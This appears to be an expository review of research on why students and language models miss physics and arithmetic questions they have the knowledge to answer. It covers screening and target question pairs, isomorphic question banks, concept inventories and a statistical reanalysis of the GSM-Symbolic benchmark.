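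Among students who chose the crossing point, those who had passed the screening questions looked at it longer than those who had not. Speirs and Sandlin take this as a sign of conflict between the students' first idea and what they knew about slopes. But students who passed the screening questions also spent longer on the target question as a whole, so they may just have been working more carefully.

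Response times show that the wrong idea can also form faster than the right one. In *Response Times and Misconception-like Responses to Science Questions*, Heckler, Scaife and Sayre (2010) asked students to compare two points marked on a curve. On the difficult graphs, the higher point had the smaller slope. Some students compared the slopes, some a car's speeds, and some the strengths of an electric field, which is the slope of a graph of electric potential. All three groups saw the same curves, but they scored 94% for slope, 72% for speed and 47% for electric field. Almost all the wrong answers were the higher point, and for speed and electric field they typically came about half a second sooner than the right ones.

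Another 18 students simply compared heights or slopes as fast as they could. They were right more than 97% of the time on both tasks, but slopes took longer, with an average of 1.22 seconds compared with 0.79 seconds for heights. Heckler and colleagues then made some students wait three seconds before answering the electric-field questions. These students scored 70%, compared with 49% for students who could answer at once.

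The delay experiment suggests that some students knew the slope mattered but answered before they compared the slopes. The evidence is modest, since only 72 students took part and the difference would arise by chance about one time in 25. The students saw a message while they waited that told them to consider their answer carefully, and this message, rather than the extra time, may have helped.

Noise does not explain the errors on the electric-field graphs, because most students in the first experiment got either all eight difficult graphs right or all eight wrong. A stable misconception would also produce this consistency, so the response times do not establish whether the students who were always wrong had the knowledge.

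A distraction can also come partly from physics that students learned in class, rather than from a visual feature. In *Reinforcing mindware or supporting cognitive reflection*, Lindsey, Boudreaux and colleagues (2024) asked students about balls falling at terminal speed, the constant speed that a falling object eventually reaches. Two of the balls have the same weight but different sizes. Neither is accelerating, so the air resistance on each equals its weight and is the same for both. Well under half of the students compared the air resistance forces correctly. Many said that the larger ball must have more air resistance, and some cited the drag formula, which contains the ball's cross-sectional area. But the formula also contains the square of the speed, and the larger ball falls just slowly enough to cancel the effect of its size.

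### A pulse that doubles in width

Kryjevskaia and colleagues also wrote a pair of questions about waves, which Kellar later examined in detail. A student holds the free end of a stretched spring, which is attached to a second spring on its right. In experiment 1, the student moves the free end up and down once, sending a pulse along the left spring and into the right one. In experiment 2, the student changes something and the pulse in the left spring becomes twice as wide. The hand motion takes the same time as before, and the tension and the right spring are unchanged. The screening question is what the student changed. The target question is how the pulse widths in the right spring compare between the two experiments.

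The width of a pulse is the distance that its front travels while the hand is moving. If the hand moves for a time Δ*t* and the pulse travels at speed *v*, then

width = *v* × Δ*t*, where *v* = √(*F*/*μ*)

Here *F* is the tension and *μ* is the spring's mass per unit length, not a coefficient of friction. Since the hand takes the same time in both experiments, a pulse of twice the width must travel twice as fast. The tension is also the same, so the mass per unit length must have fallen to a quarter of what it was. The student must have replaced the left spring with a lighter one.

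The pulse's width in the right spring is its speed there multiplied by how long the junction between the springs moves. The speed is the same in both experiments because the right spring and the tension are the same. The time is also the same, because the wider pulse arrives faster by the same factor. Suppose the hand moves for 0.2 seconds and the pulse travels at 3 m/s in the original left spring, which makes it 0.6 m wide. In the lighter spring, it travels at 6 m/s and is 1.2 m wide. Either pulse takes 0.2 seconds to pass the junction. If pulses travel at 4 m/s in the right spring, the pulse there is 0.8 m wide in both experiments.

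The doubled pulse width in the left spring is the salient distracting feature. Most students who missed the target question thought that a wider pulse on the left would produce a wider one on the right. Some reasoned that a faster pulse on the left would cause a faster one on the right, and others that a wider pulse would take longer to pass the junction. The mistake about the junction suggests that the screening question may not test all the knowledge students need, because a student can work out that the left spring changed without knowing how long the junction moves.

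### The answers of 1,223 students

Kellar tested the pair of questions with Paula Heron at the University of Washington. Their study also appeared as a journal article, *Distinguishing between students’ conceptual understanding and reasoning approaches* (2025). Between autumn 2020 and spring 2022, they put the questions in online quizzes for 1,223 students taking calculus-based courses on waves and optics. The students had attended lectures on the topic but not yet the small-group tutorials, and they got credit for completing the quiz even if their answers were wrong.

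| | Target right | Target wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening right** | 333 | 290 | 623 |
| **Screening wrong** | 102 | 498 | 600 |
| **Total** | 435 | 788 | 1,223 |

Of the 623 students who passed the screening question, 290 (47%) failed the target. Of the 600 who failed the screening question, 102 (17%) got the target right. If results on the two questions were unrelated, about 623 × 435 ÷ 1,223 = 222 students would have got both right. The actual number was 333, so passing the screening question predicts success on the target, but far from perfectly.

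The target question was harder than the screening question, with 36% of students answering it correctly compared with 51%, but we can't tell why from these figures. Pairs in which only the screening answer was right outnumbered pairs in which only the target answer was right by almost three to one.

Kryjevskaia and colleagues had earlier put the same pair on a course exam taken by 169 students. Of these, 75% passed the screening question, and 31% of those who passed failed the target. With roughly 127 students in that group, chance alone would not explain the difference from 47%. The exam came after more teaching, and students had to justify their answers for marks. They may have known more by then, or checked their answers more carefully because they were being marked. So the 47% is specific to the students tested and the conditions they were tested under.

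The scoring was also more lenient in the later study. Kellar and Heron accepted any answer to the screening question that said the spring or one of its properties had changed, even if the student thought the lighter spring would be slower. On the target question, they accepted "equal" whatever the explanation. Some of the 623 students who passed the screening question may therefore have had only part of the knowledge, and some of the 333 who got both right may have reached the second answer by faulty reasoning.

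### Testing the diagnosis

Attributing the 290 failures to recognition failure requires two assumptions. The first is that the screening question correctly separates students who have the knowledge needed for the target question from those who do not. The second is that, among students who have it, success on the target depends largely on whether they reflect on the misleading first idea. Kellar and Heron drew two testable predictions from each assumption.

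| Assumption | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The screening question identifies who has the knowledge | Students who fail it should also fail the target. Students who pass it should do well on related questions without a distracting feature. |
| Students who have the knowledge fail because they do not reflect | Among those who pass the screening question, more reflective students should do better on the target. Encouraging reflection without teaching new physics should improve answers. |

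Of the 600 students who failed the screening question, 83% also failed the target, compared with 64% of all students. Kellar and Heron suspect that some of the 102 exceptions were lucky guesses. The pulse in the right spring can only be wider, narrower or equally wide, so a blind guesser would be right about a third of the time. About half of the 600 would have had to guess to produce all 102 correct answers by luck. Other students may have known the physics but made a mistake on the screening question. Students could also reach "equal" by a shortcut, reasoning that the right spring is the same and so nothing about its pulse can have changed.

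To find out whether students who passed understood how a pulse moves, Kellar and Heron added "bug questions." In the early versions, a ladybug sits on the student's hand and a bumblebee sits on the junction. Students compare how long the two insects take to move up and down in each experiment. The times are always equal, because the hand sets the duration of the movement everywhere along the springs. The screening question leaves out this fact about the junction.

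A later version used a single rope with a ladybug resting halfway along it. Students had to say how moving the hand up and down in half the time would affect the time the front of the pulse takes to reach the ladybug and the time the ladybug takes to move up and down. The first stays the same because the rope has not changed, and the second halves because the hand takes half as long to move up and down.

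Of the 623 students who had passed the screening question, 418 (67%) got the bug questions right, compared with 299 (50%) of the 600 who had failed it. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Since half of the students who failed the screening question could answer related questions, it may have failed many who understood pulses. Kellar and Heron were less worried about these students than about those who passed without understanding pulses, because the diagnosis of recognition failure applies only to students who passed.

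The bug questions give a lower limit on recognition failure. Among the students who passed the screening question, 205 missed the bug questions and 290 missed the target. Even if all 205 were among the 290, at least 85 students must have passed both checks and still missed the target. That is 14% of those who passed the screening question, well below the headline figure of 47%. The true share could be anywhere between the two, and lucky guesses could push it below 14%. In several versions the bug questions came after the target, so some students may have worked out the timing only when they reached the bug questions.

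To test the prediction about reflection, Kellar and Heron used the cognitive reflection test, which consists of the bat-and-ball puzzle and two others that suggest a wrong answer. Among students who had passed the screening question, 58% of those who solved two or three puzzles got the target question right (264 of 458), compared with 42% of those who solved none or one (69 of 165). The odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.4 with each additional puzzle solved. Kellar found a similar pattern with the two friction boxes, where the factor was about 1.6.

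This result supports the theory less strongly than it first appears to, because students with high reflection scores also did better on the screening question, which is supposed to need little reflection. The pass rate was 54% for them and 43% for students with low scores. That 11-point gap is not much smaller than the 16-point gap on the target question. Kellar and Heron suggest that the screening question may require some reflection after all. Students who do well on the puzzles may also be better at tests in general, since puzzle scores correlate with scores on the SAT, a college admissions exam.

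Many students do not fit the theory's prediction. Of the reflective students who passed the screening question, 42% still failed the target. Some may have reflected but lacked the knowledge to find the error (hazard D), and others may have felt so sure of their first idea that they never questioned it. The puzzles also could not distinguish well among the stronger students, because the most common score was three out of three. For other questions, Kellar cites one study of Newton's third law that found a link between reflection scores and success on target questions, and another on forces that found none.

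Evidence on encouraging reflection is mixed too. After Kellar and Heron's students considered two fictional students' arguments about the pulse, more of them got the target question right, especially those who had passed the screening question. Speirs and colleagues likewise found that information refuting the first idea helped mainly students who had shown the relevant knowledge. But Kellar and Heron's fictional students agreed that the pulse's speed in the right spring was unchanged, so their arguments reminded the real students of some of the physics as well as prompting them to think again. In *Failure to Engage* (Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and Lê, 2014), three ways of encouraging reflection did not appear to make students' checking more productive, even for those with a robust understanding.

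Noise in students' answers is a further complication. In Kellar and Heron's table, 32% of the pairs are split, but this cannot be compared directly with the 18% that Lasry and colleagues found by repeating the same questions, because the two pulse questions differ in difficulty. Kellar and Heron repeated the target question only after the exercise meant to change students' minds, so their data cannot show how many of the 290 students would have answered correctly on another attempt without it.

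## The same physics question banks given to students and to language models

Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used generative AI to write 666 introductory physics questions, grouped into 28 banks of isomorphic questions. They wanted to let students sit an exam at different times without being able to pass on the answers. More than 200 students at a public university in the southeastern United States answered questions from 20 of the banks across three midterm exams. Seventeen open-weight language models answered the numerical and multiple-choice banks.

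Singh and Kellar each compared questions that differed in a misleading cue, such as friction or a doubled pulse. Liu and colleagues' question banks test whether new stories and numbers are enough to change who gets a question right, without any deliberately added cues.

### Changing the story and the numbers

In one bank, somebody or something pushes or pulls an object across a rough surface at constant velocity, with a force *F* at an angle *θ* to the horizontal. If the force points upward, it also takes some of the weight off the ground. The horizontal part of the force must equal the friction, so

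*F* cos *θ* = *μ*(*mg* − *F* sin *θ*), which gives *F* = *μmg* / (cos *θ* + *μ* sin *θ*)

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to surface features. Contextual changes affect the story, which might have a traveller dragging a backpack over asphalt or a dog pulling a sled along an icy path. Structural changes affect the numbers, the direction of the force and which quantity the student has to find.

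A chain of prompts handles the two kinds separately. The first prompt asks a language model for ten settings. The second asks it to choose values that suit each setting and run a short program to check that the force is positive and realistic. Later prompts ask it to choose the unknown quantity and write the question and solution. At least one physics lecturer then reviews each bank.

Some odd questions passed the checks. For example, the published sled question gives a coefficient of friction of 0.59, which is far too high for a sled on ice. The formula still gives an answer of about 51 N, but a student who knows how slippery ice is may suspect a mistake.

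### How equal the questions were

Each student got one question drawn at random from each bank. Liu and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely results at least this uneven would be if every variant in a bank were equally hard. They called a bank homogeneous if this probability was above 5%. In the first version of the paper, 11 of 15 banks (73%) were homogeneous, and in the latest version, 15 of 20 (75%) were. If the variants were equally hard in all 20 banks, about one bank would fail the test by chance. Five failed, so some banks probably contain harder variants.

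Passing the test is weaker evidence, because few students saw each variant. In the bank on angled forces, 247 students shared 20 variants, about 12 per variant. Chance alone would give the variants' scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the first version reports 13.5, which is consistent with equal difficulty. But a bank of 48 variants about a block at rest on a slope, with only about five students per variant, also passed. Its standard deviation was 26 points, where chance would give about 21. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limited power.

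The students could also practise on the full banks before the exam, so some may have seen their exact question already. That would tend to even out the scores.

Each student answered only one variant per bank, so even a perfectly uniform bank would not show that individual students are consistent. The study of the magnet and the gecko had the same limitation. The models answered every variant, but only once, so some of their inconsistency may be noise.

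### What the correlation shows

For each variant, Liu and colleagues compared the share of students who got it right with the share of models that did. They measured agreement within each bank with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The first version of the paper reported correlations of up to 0.594. In the latest version, they range from −0.372 to 0.537.

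The maximum correlation overstates the typical agreement. Across the 15 banks in the first version, the median correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in students' scores.

The correlation of 0.537 comes from a bank about mechanical energy. With about 12 students per variant, roughly half of the variation in that bank is sampling noise, so even a perfect predictor of difficulty would reach only about 0.7. By that standard, the models predicted which variants were hard rather well. But this bank failed the homogeneity test. Models can predict differences in difficulty only where the variants differ, so a high correlation is most likely in banks whose questions were not equivalent.

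A correlation also cannot show that students and models fail for the same reason. When a question has an extra calculation step, a student may fail because they run out of time, and a model because it loses track of a quantity. To look for causes, Liu and colleagues read the answers that one model, Qwen3-32B, gave to the energy bank. The model did unusually badly on six variants, three of which were also the hardest for students.

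In one of the three, a 250 kg boat coasts towards a dock at 3.0 m/s. It travels 5.0 m against a drag force of 150 N, then hits an elastic net, which stretches 2.0 m as it stops the boat. The question asks for the net's spring constant. The boat starts with 1,125 J of kinetic energy and loses 750 J to drag before it reaches the net. Drag removes another 300 J while the net stretches, so the net absorbs only 75 J and its spring constant is 37.5 N/m. The model left out the drag during the stretch, which gives 187.5 N/m.

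Liu and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of world knowledge. It could equally be a recognition failure, because the model had already accounted for drag over the first 5 metres and may well be able to state that a boat at a dock is in water. A screening question could have distinguished between these explanations.

A bank on moments of inertia had a similar overlap. Three of its hardest variants for students were among the four hardest for the models, and in all three a thin ring has its edge at the pivot. A ring of mass *m* and diameter *d* contributes *md*²/4 for rotation about its own centre, plus another *md*²/4 because its centre is half a diameter from the pivot. The models often omitted or miscalculated the second term. Liu and colleagues suggest that the students overlooked this term too, which is plausible, but the shared difficulty does not establish that they did. Comparing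 the wrong options that the students and models chose would be a more direct test.

The pooled scores also combine models of very different ability. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The four models with fewer than 4 billion parameters answered 16% of the numerical questions and 26% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the seven with 14 billion or more scored 84% and 72%. Liu and colleagues describe these as floor and ceiling effects, although the small models got some questions right and the large ones missed many. Training mattered as well as size. A basic 4-billion-parameter model answered 34% of the numerical questions correctly, while a version trained to reason at length answered 92% correctly.

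A very small model that fails a question probably doesn't know the physics at all, but if a large model fails a single variant, there is a more serious possibility that it knows the physics and didn't recognize that it applied. Averaging all 17 models hides this difference.

### Where students and models part ways

The largest gap was on a bank about the flight times of projectiles. According to the paper's first version, students got 87% right and the models 27%. According to the latest version, the questions depended on a figure that the text-only models never received. Their failures therefore don't show whether they knew the physics.

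Other gaps are harder to explain. Students scored 80% on calculating acceleration from forces and 82% on two-dimensional collisions, while the models averaged 52% on both. Student and model scores on the variants in these banks were almost uncorrelated, so the variants that were harder for students were not consistently harder for the models. Noise limits what these correlations can show, especially since student scores were high and so varied little between variants.

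Some of the variants that Qwen3-32B failed turned out to be ambiguous. In one, a stunt performer falls from a height of 15 m onto a crash mat, which compresses by 1.5 m. It is unclear whether the 15 m is measured from the ground or from the top of the mat. The model could not ask which was meant, but students did during the exam, and the instructor clarified it for the whole class, so the students' scores showed no problem.

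Another variant may also be ambiguous, although Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the model. A ball enters a patch of mud 2.0 m long and hits an elastic band when "nearing the middle." The intended distance is 1.0 m. The model used 2.0 m, which is clearly wrong, but a ball nearing the middle has not yet travelled 1.0 m either.

Liu and colleagues do not say how many of their questions were faulty. The system that Wu and Ismaili tested did worse on conceptual questions, with 76% solvable as written, compared with 89% of the whole set. One question asked which statement about modelling was correct, but one of the options used the phrase "first-pass calculation," which has no fixed scientific meaning. The conceptual questions were 19 sets of variants of four originals, so one original that nearly always failed could account for most of the faults.

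About 5% of all the questions no longer tested the original physics, and some others hardly changed. When the original question was about an abstract "object" with a "displacement," the system found a new scenario only 5% of the time and otherwise only changed the numbers.

If 11% of the variants in a test can't be solved as written, a model that never makes a mistake could appear to fail up to 11% of them.

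### Models on concept inventories

Concept inventories such as the Force Concept Inventory use common student mistakes as wrong answer options, so they can show whether a model makes the same mistakes. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, screenshots of many physics inventories in up to 35 languages. In every subject except laboratory skills, GPT-4o scored higher than the average undergraduate did after instruction.

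Translation changes the wording of a question but is meant to keep the physics the same. GPT-4o did best in English and other European languages, so the wording mattered somewhat, but the same questions tended to be hard in every language. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the content or the pictures. But many of the inventories have circulated for years, and Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o had been trained on them.

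Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem with a 21-question test on relative motion that had never been online. They gave each question to three models 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with its reasoning mode off, and 85% to 86% with it on. The 267 physics students who had taken the test averaged 62%.

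The repeated runs separate noise from stable errors. In one question, a pendulum with a rigid rod swings inside a freely falling frame. Gravity has no effect there, so the bob moves in a circle at constant speed. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 got this right in 60% of runs, so for two runs with the same wording, one would be right and the other wrong 48% of the time. With reasoning on, it was right in every run.

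In another question, a drone flies straight across a river while Alice passes on a boat moving at right angles to it. In her frame, the drone's speed is √(*v*² + *u*²), where *v* and *u* are the ground speeds of the drone and the boat. This is always greater than *v*. About 84% of students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 without reasoning incorrectly answered in all 30 runs that it depended on the speeds, and turning reasoning on barely helped.

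GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer to a relative velocity question about a drone. The model had to describe the picture before answering, and it described the drone's path as slanting along the river. It had mistaken the perspective of the drawing for the real direction of flight. Its answer would have been reasonable for a slanting path. A written description is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer, but here it explains the choice better than a lack of physics knowledge, which a reader might infer from the score alone.

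GPT-5.2's wrong answers also differed from the students'. On seven questions, it chose one particular wrong option in more than 20% of runs without reasoning. None of these options was the students' most common wrong answer.

| Question | GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer | Students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | D (23%) | A (15%) |
| 4 (drone and boat) | C (100%) | B (9%) |
| 15 (fluid on a frictionless slope) | E (93%) | A (30%) |
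| 16 (fluid on a slope with friction) | A (70%) | C (24%) |
| 17 (falling pendulum) | B (40%) | A (27%) |
| 20 | B (47%) | A (42%) |
| 21 (orbital motion) | D (57%) | A (10%) |

The models also correctly answered questions on which many students made the same mistake. On question 11, 40% of students chose the same wrong option, while all three models were right every time. An earlier study by Wheeler and Scherr, which Tufino and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT's wrong answers often resembled student misconceptions. The errors in the newer study may look different partly because so many of them began with a misread picture.

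Tufino and colleagues reworded one question. The Italian original refers to a reference frame attached to a body, and the English translation called the frame "comoving." GPT-5.2 without reasoning answered correctly in one of 30 runs. When they replaced "comoving" with "attached," it answered correctly in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models answered correctly every time with either word.

The change is too large to be explained by noise, but GPT-5.2 often took "comoving" to mean that the frame matches the body's velocity only for an instant, which makes it a different question. The failure therefore looks more like the result of a poor translation than of brittle physics ability. Tufino and colleagues tried the new word only after the old one had caused problems, so the result does not show how often rewording would matter on other questions.

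### What is left to detect

Current models solve most ordinary physics problems. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz et al., 2026) tested leading models from late 2025 on 18 university-level problems. ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 97% and 100% in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. For this study, physicists checked the questions and the marking in six benchmarks. On a set of undergraduate problems, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 78% and 87% before the corrections and between 88% and 92% after them. The physicists also examined 152 questions from three benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In 148 of them, the question or the marking was at fault.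 For example, one marking program rejected *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number.

A model that scores high on both the originals and the variants can be inconsistent on only a few pairs. If it gets 98% right on both, it can get just one of the two questions right in at most 4% of pairs. If its accuracy instead fell from 98% on the originals to 95% on the variants, with 4% of pairs right only on the original and 1% right only on the variant, an evaluator would need about 430 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Over those 430 pairs, the model would get about 13 fewer variants right than originals. If 11% of the variants were faulty, there would be about 47 faulty variants, easily enough to hide a fall of that size or to create a false one.

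Generating variants by formula should reduce the number of faults. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), a program can change the numbers in 100 of the questions and recalculate the answers. *EngiBench* (2025) varies engineering problems in three ways. One variant changes the wording or numbers, another supplies the relevant knowledge, and a third removes the engineering context and leaves only the mathematics. If a model fails the original but solves the version that supplies the knowledge, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation for the failure.

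A model with a high average score can also fail consistently on a particular kind of question, as the drone example shows. Its remaining errors suggest which kinds of question to examine. One of Donaldson and colleagues' diagram problems has a horizontal force acting on an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did much better. Donaldson and colleagues think the older models assumed the familiar version when they could not read the diagram.

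GPT-5.6-Sol made a comparable mistake on a harder problem, without a diagram, about a projectile that explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, at least until one of them lands. In the simplest version, the fragments land together, so their landing points show where the centre of mass came down. In this problem they could land at different times, in which case the landing points are not the fragments' positions at a single moment. The model used the argument from the simplest version in all four attempts.

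Ansari and colleagues class this error as a valid result applied outside its scope, which also describes students who use *μN* for the friction on a car that is not close to slipping. They conclude that knowing the physics does not ensure that a model checks whether a result applies. But they did not ask GPT-5.6-Sol separately whether the argument requires the fragments to land together. If it could answer that question correctly, its error would be a recognition failure.

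## Grade-school mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K, released in 2021, is a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Because it has been available since then and is very popular, some of its problems may be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote 100 of the problems with new names and numbers and tested 25 models on the new versions. Most models scored lower than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were instead imitating solution steps from their training data.

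Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, first posted the paper in October 2024, and it drew millions of views on social media. The strongest models they tested were GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are out of date. But the dispute over what the falling scores meant still matters to anyone who writes variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez re-ran 20 of the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

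### One problem and its template

In one of the original problems, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made a template by replacing the name, the relative and the numbers with variables and giving each number a range. The first three kinds of toy can each number from 5 to 100, the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, and all the toys together from 100 to 500. The only condition is that the four kinds of toy add up to the total. A program fills in the values and calculates the answer. The table shows the original, a variant from the benchmark about a woman called Valeria, and another set of numbers that the template permits.

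| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Sophie) | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant (Valeria) | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Another permitted variant | 12 | 64 | 25 | 211 | 110 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and arranged them in 50 sets, each with one variant from every template. The prompt began with eight worked examples, and the models ran at temperature zero. The team reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

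They also checked that the original numbers satisfied each template's conditions. Sophie's numbers add up to her total, but 62 toys and 14 balls are both outside the template's ranges, so the published template cannot produce the problem it came from. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) pointed this out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* within weeks of the original paper's release.

### The scores in 2024

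Gemma2-9b-it, an open model from Google, got 87% of the original questions right and averaged 79.1% on the variants. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also differed between the 50 sets of variants. The gap between the worst and best sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this variation striking because the sets differed only in names and numbers.

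Ivanova and colleagues replied that some variation is inevitable. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart, a larger gap than those that surprised Mirzadeh and colleagues.

The fall in the average is harder to dismiss. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried changing only the names, only the numbers, and then both.

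| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

Changing only the names did not hurt performance, and five of the six models did slightly better. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a model that had memorised the toy problem's answer, 14, would still be right with new names, though not with new numbers. Contamination therefore predicts that new numbers will hurt performance and new names will not, but so does the simpler explanation that the new numbers are harder to add up.

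Harder arithmetic doesn't explain all the results in the table. Phi-3-medium scored 89% on both the original questions and the versions with new numbers, but 82.5% when the names changed too. If both altered versions drew their numbers from the same ranges, the arithmetic was equally hard, and the drop must have something to do with the names.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, reducing the bill to $24, and a second takes 25% off any bill over $10, reducing it to $18. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two, while GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 93.9% and 88.0%. These problems need more steps, so they are not variants of the originals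 in the sense used here. As Ivanova and colleagues noted, every extra operation is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time will complete three correctly 86% of the time, but six only 74% of the time.

### Why fifty variants are not fifty separate tests

Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately. Three did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

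Two of those four results may come from errors in the original data. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table lists the same variant score (74.6%) and standard deviation (2.94 points) for Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version. Four pairs of Gemma models also have identical entries. When Długosz and colleagues re-ran the two Llama models, the base model scored 47.4% on the variants and the instruction-tuned model scored 69.9%, so the base model no longer did better on variants than on originals. One of the three significant falls, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, was only from 48.0% to 47.7% in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in model versions or prompt details may explain such differences, but the five identical pairs look more like copying errors.

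The statistical test was also a compromise. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published their results question by question, so Ivanova and colleagues had to treat the answers as independent. But all 50 variants of a template have the same story and steps, so a model that fails one is likely to fail others.

Suppose a model solves every variant of 80 templates and none of the other 20, so it gets 4,000 of the 5,000 variants right. If these were 5,000 independent answers, the standard error of its 80% score would be about 0.6 points. But the score depends on only 100 problems, so the standard error is 4 points. Some real models come close to this. Gemma-2-27b-it got 88% of the variants right in the re-run. If its answers had been independent, it would have had about a 0.1% chance of getting an original and all 50 of its variants right. But on 56% of the templates, it got either every version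 right or every version wrong.

Treating the answers as independent makes an average score look too precise, but it can make the difference between originals and variants look too uncertain. An unusually hard problem lowers the score on both the original and its variants, so much of the luck in choosing the 100 problems cancels out when the two are compared. A test that ignores the link between an original and its variants counts this luck as noise, and may miss a real drop in scores on the variants.

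Długosz and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, a standard tool in psychology and linguistics for repeated answers to related items. They fitted it separately for each language model. In the usual notation it is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

- Correct is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one. Its coefficient measures how much the rewriting changes the chance of a right answer.
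- (1|Id) gives each template, identified by its Id, its own starting level of difficulty. The original and its 50 variants share that level, so the model compares them with one another instead of with unrelated problems.

Written out in full, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Variant + *u*(Id)

where *p* is the probability of a right answer, *β*₀ sets the general level and *u*(Id) is the adjustment for the template. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a right answer. Rewriting a question multiplies the odds by e to the power *β*₁, which is called the odds ratio. For Phi-3.5-mini the odds ratio was 0.33. On a template where it had a 90% chance of solving the original, the odds were 9 to 1. A third of that is 3 to 1, so its chance of solving a variant was about 75%.

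To see how uncertain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They kept all versions of a template together so that 50 related answers were not counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

In the re-run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. The fall was significant at the 5% level for eight models. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only phi-2's fall, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant.

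The other 12 models may also have been affected. Each model answered only 100 original questions, once each, so a fall of several points could easily miss the threshold. Mathstral was among the eight models that met it, with a fall of 6.9 points, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct was not, with a fall of 7.1 points. Adding more variants would reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of it comes from the originals.

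The 20 results, 19 of them falls, are not independent, because many of the models are closely related and all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would tend to fall when the numbers changed. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which covers 48 models in several languages, accounts for the relationships between models by adding terms for the individual model, the base model it came from and its family.

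Mirzadeh and colleagues judged many of the drops in score noteworthy because the original score was more than one standard deviation from the average of the 50 sets. Even if the originals were no easier than the variants, a score that far above the average would occur about one time in six. Two standard deviations would have been a better threshold. In the re-run, the nine models that exceeded it were the eight identified by the mixed model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the original comparison was sound in principle.

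### Larger numbers

If the fall is significant, its cause still has to be identified. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges they considered close to those in GSM8K, and wrote that the range had not increased significantly. But Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from both sets of questions and found that those in the variants were significantly larger. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

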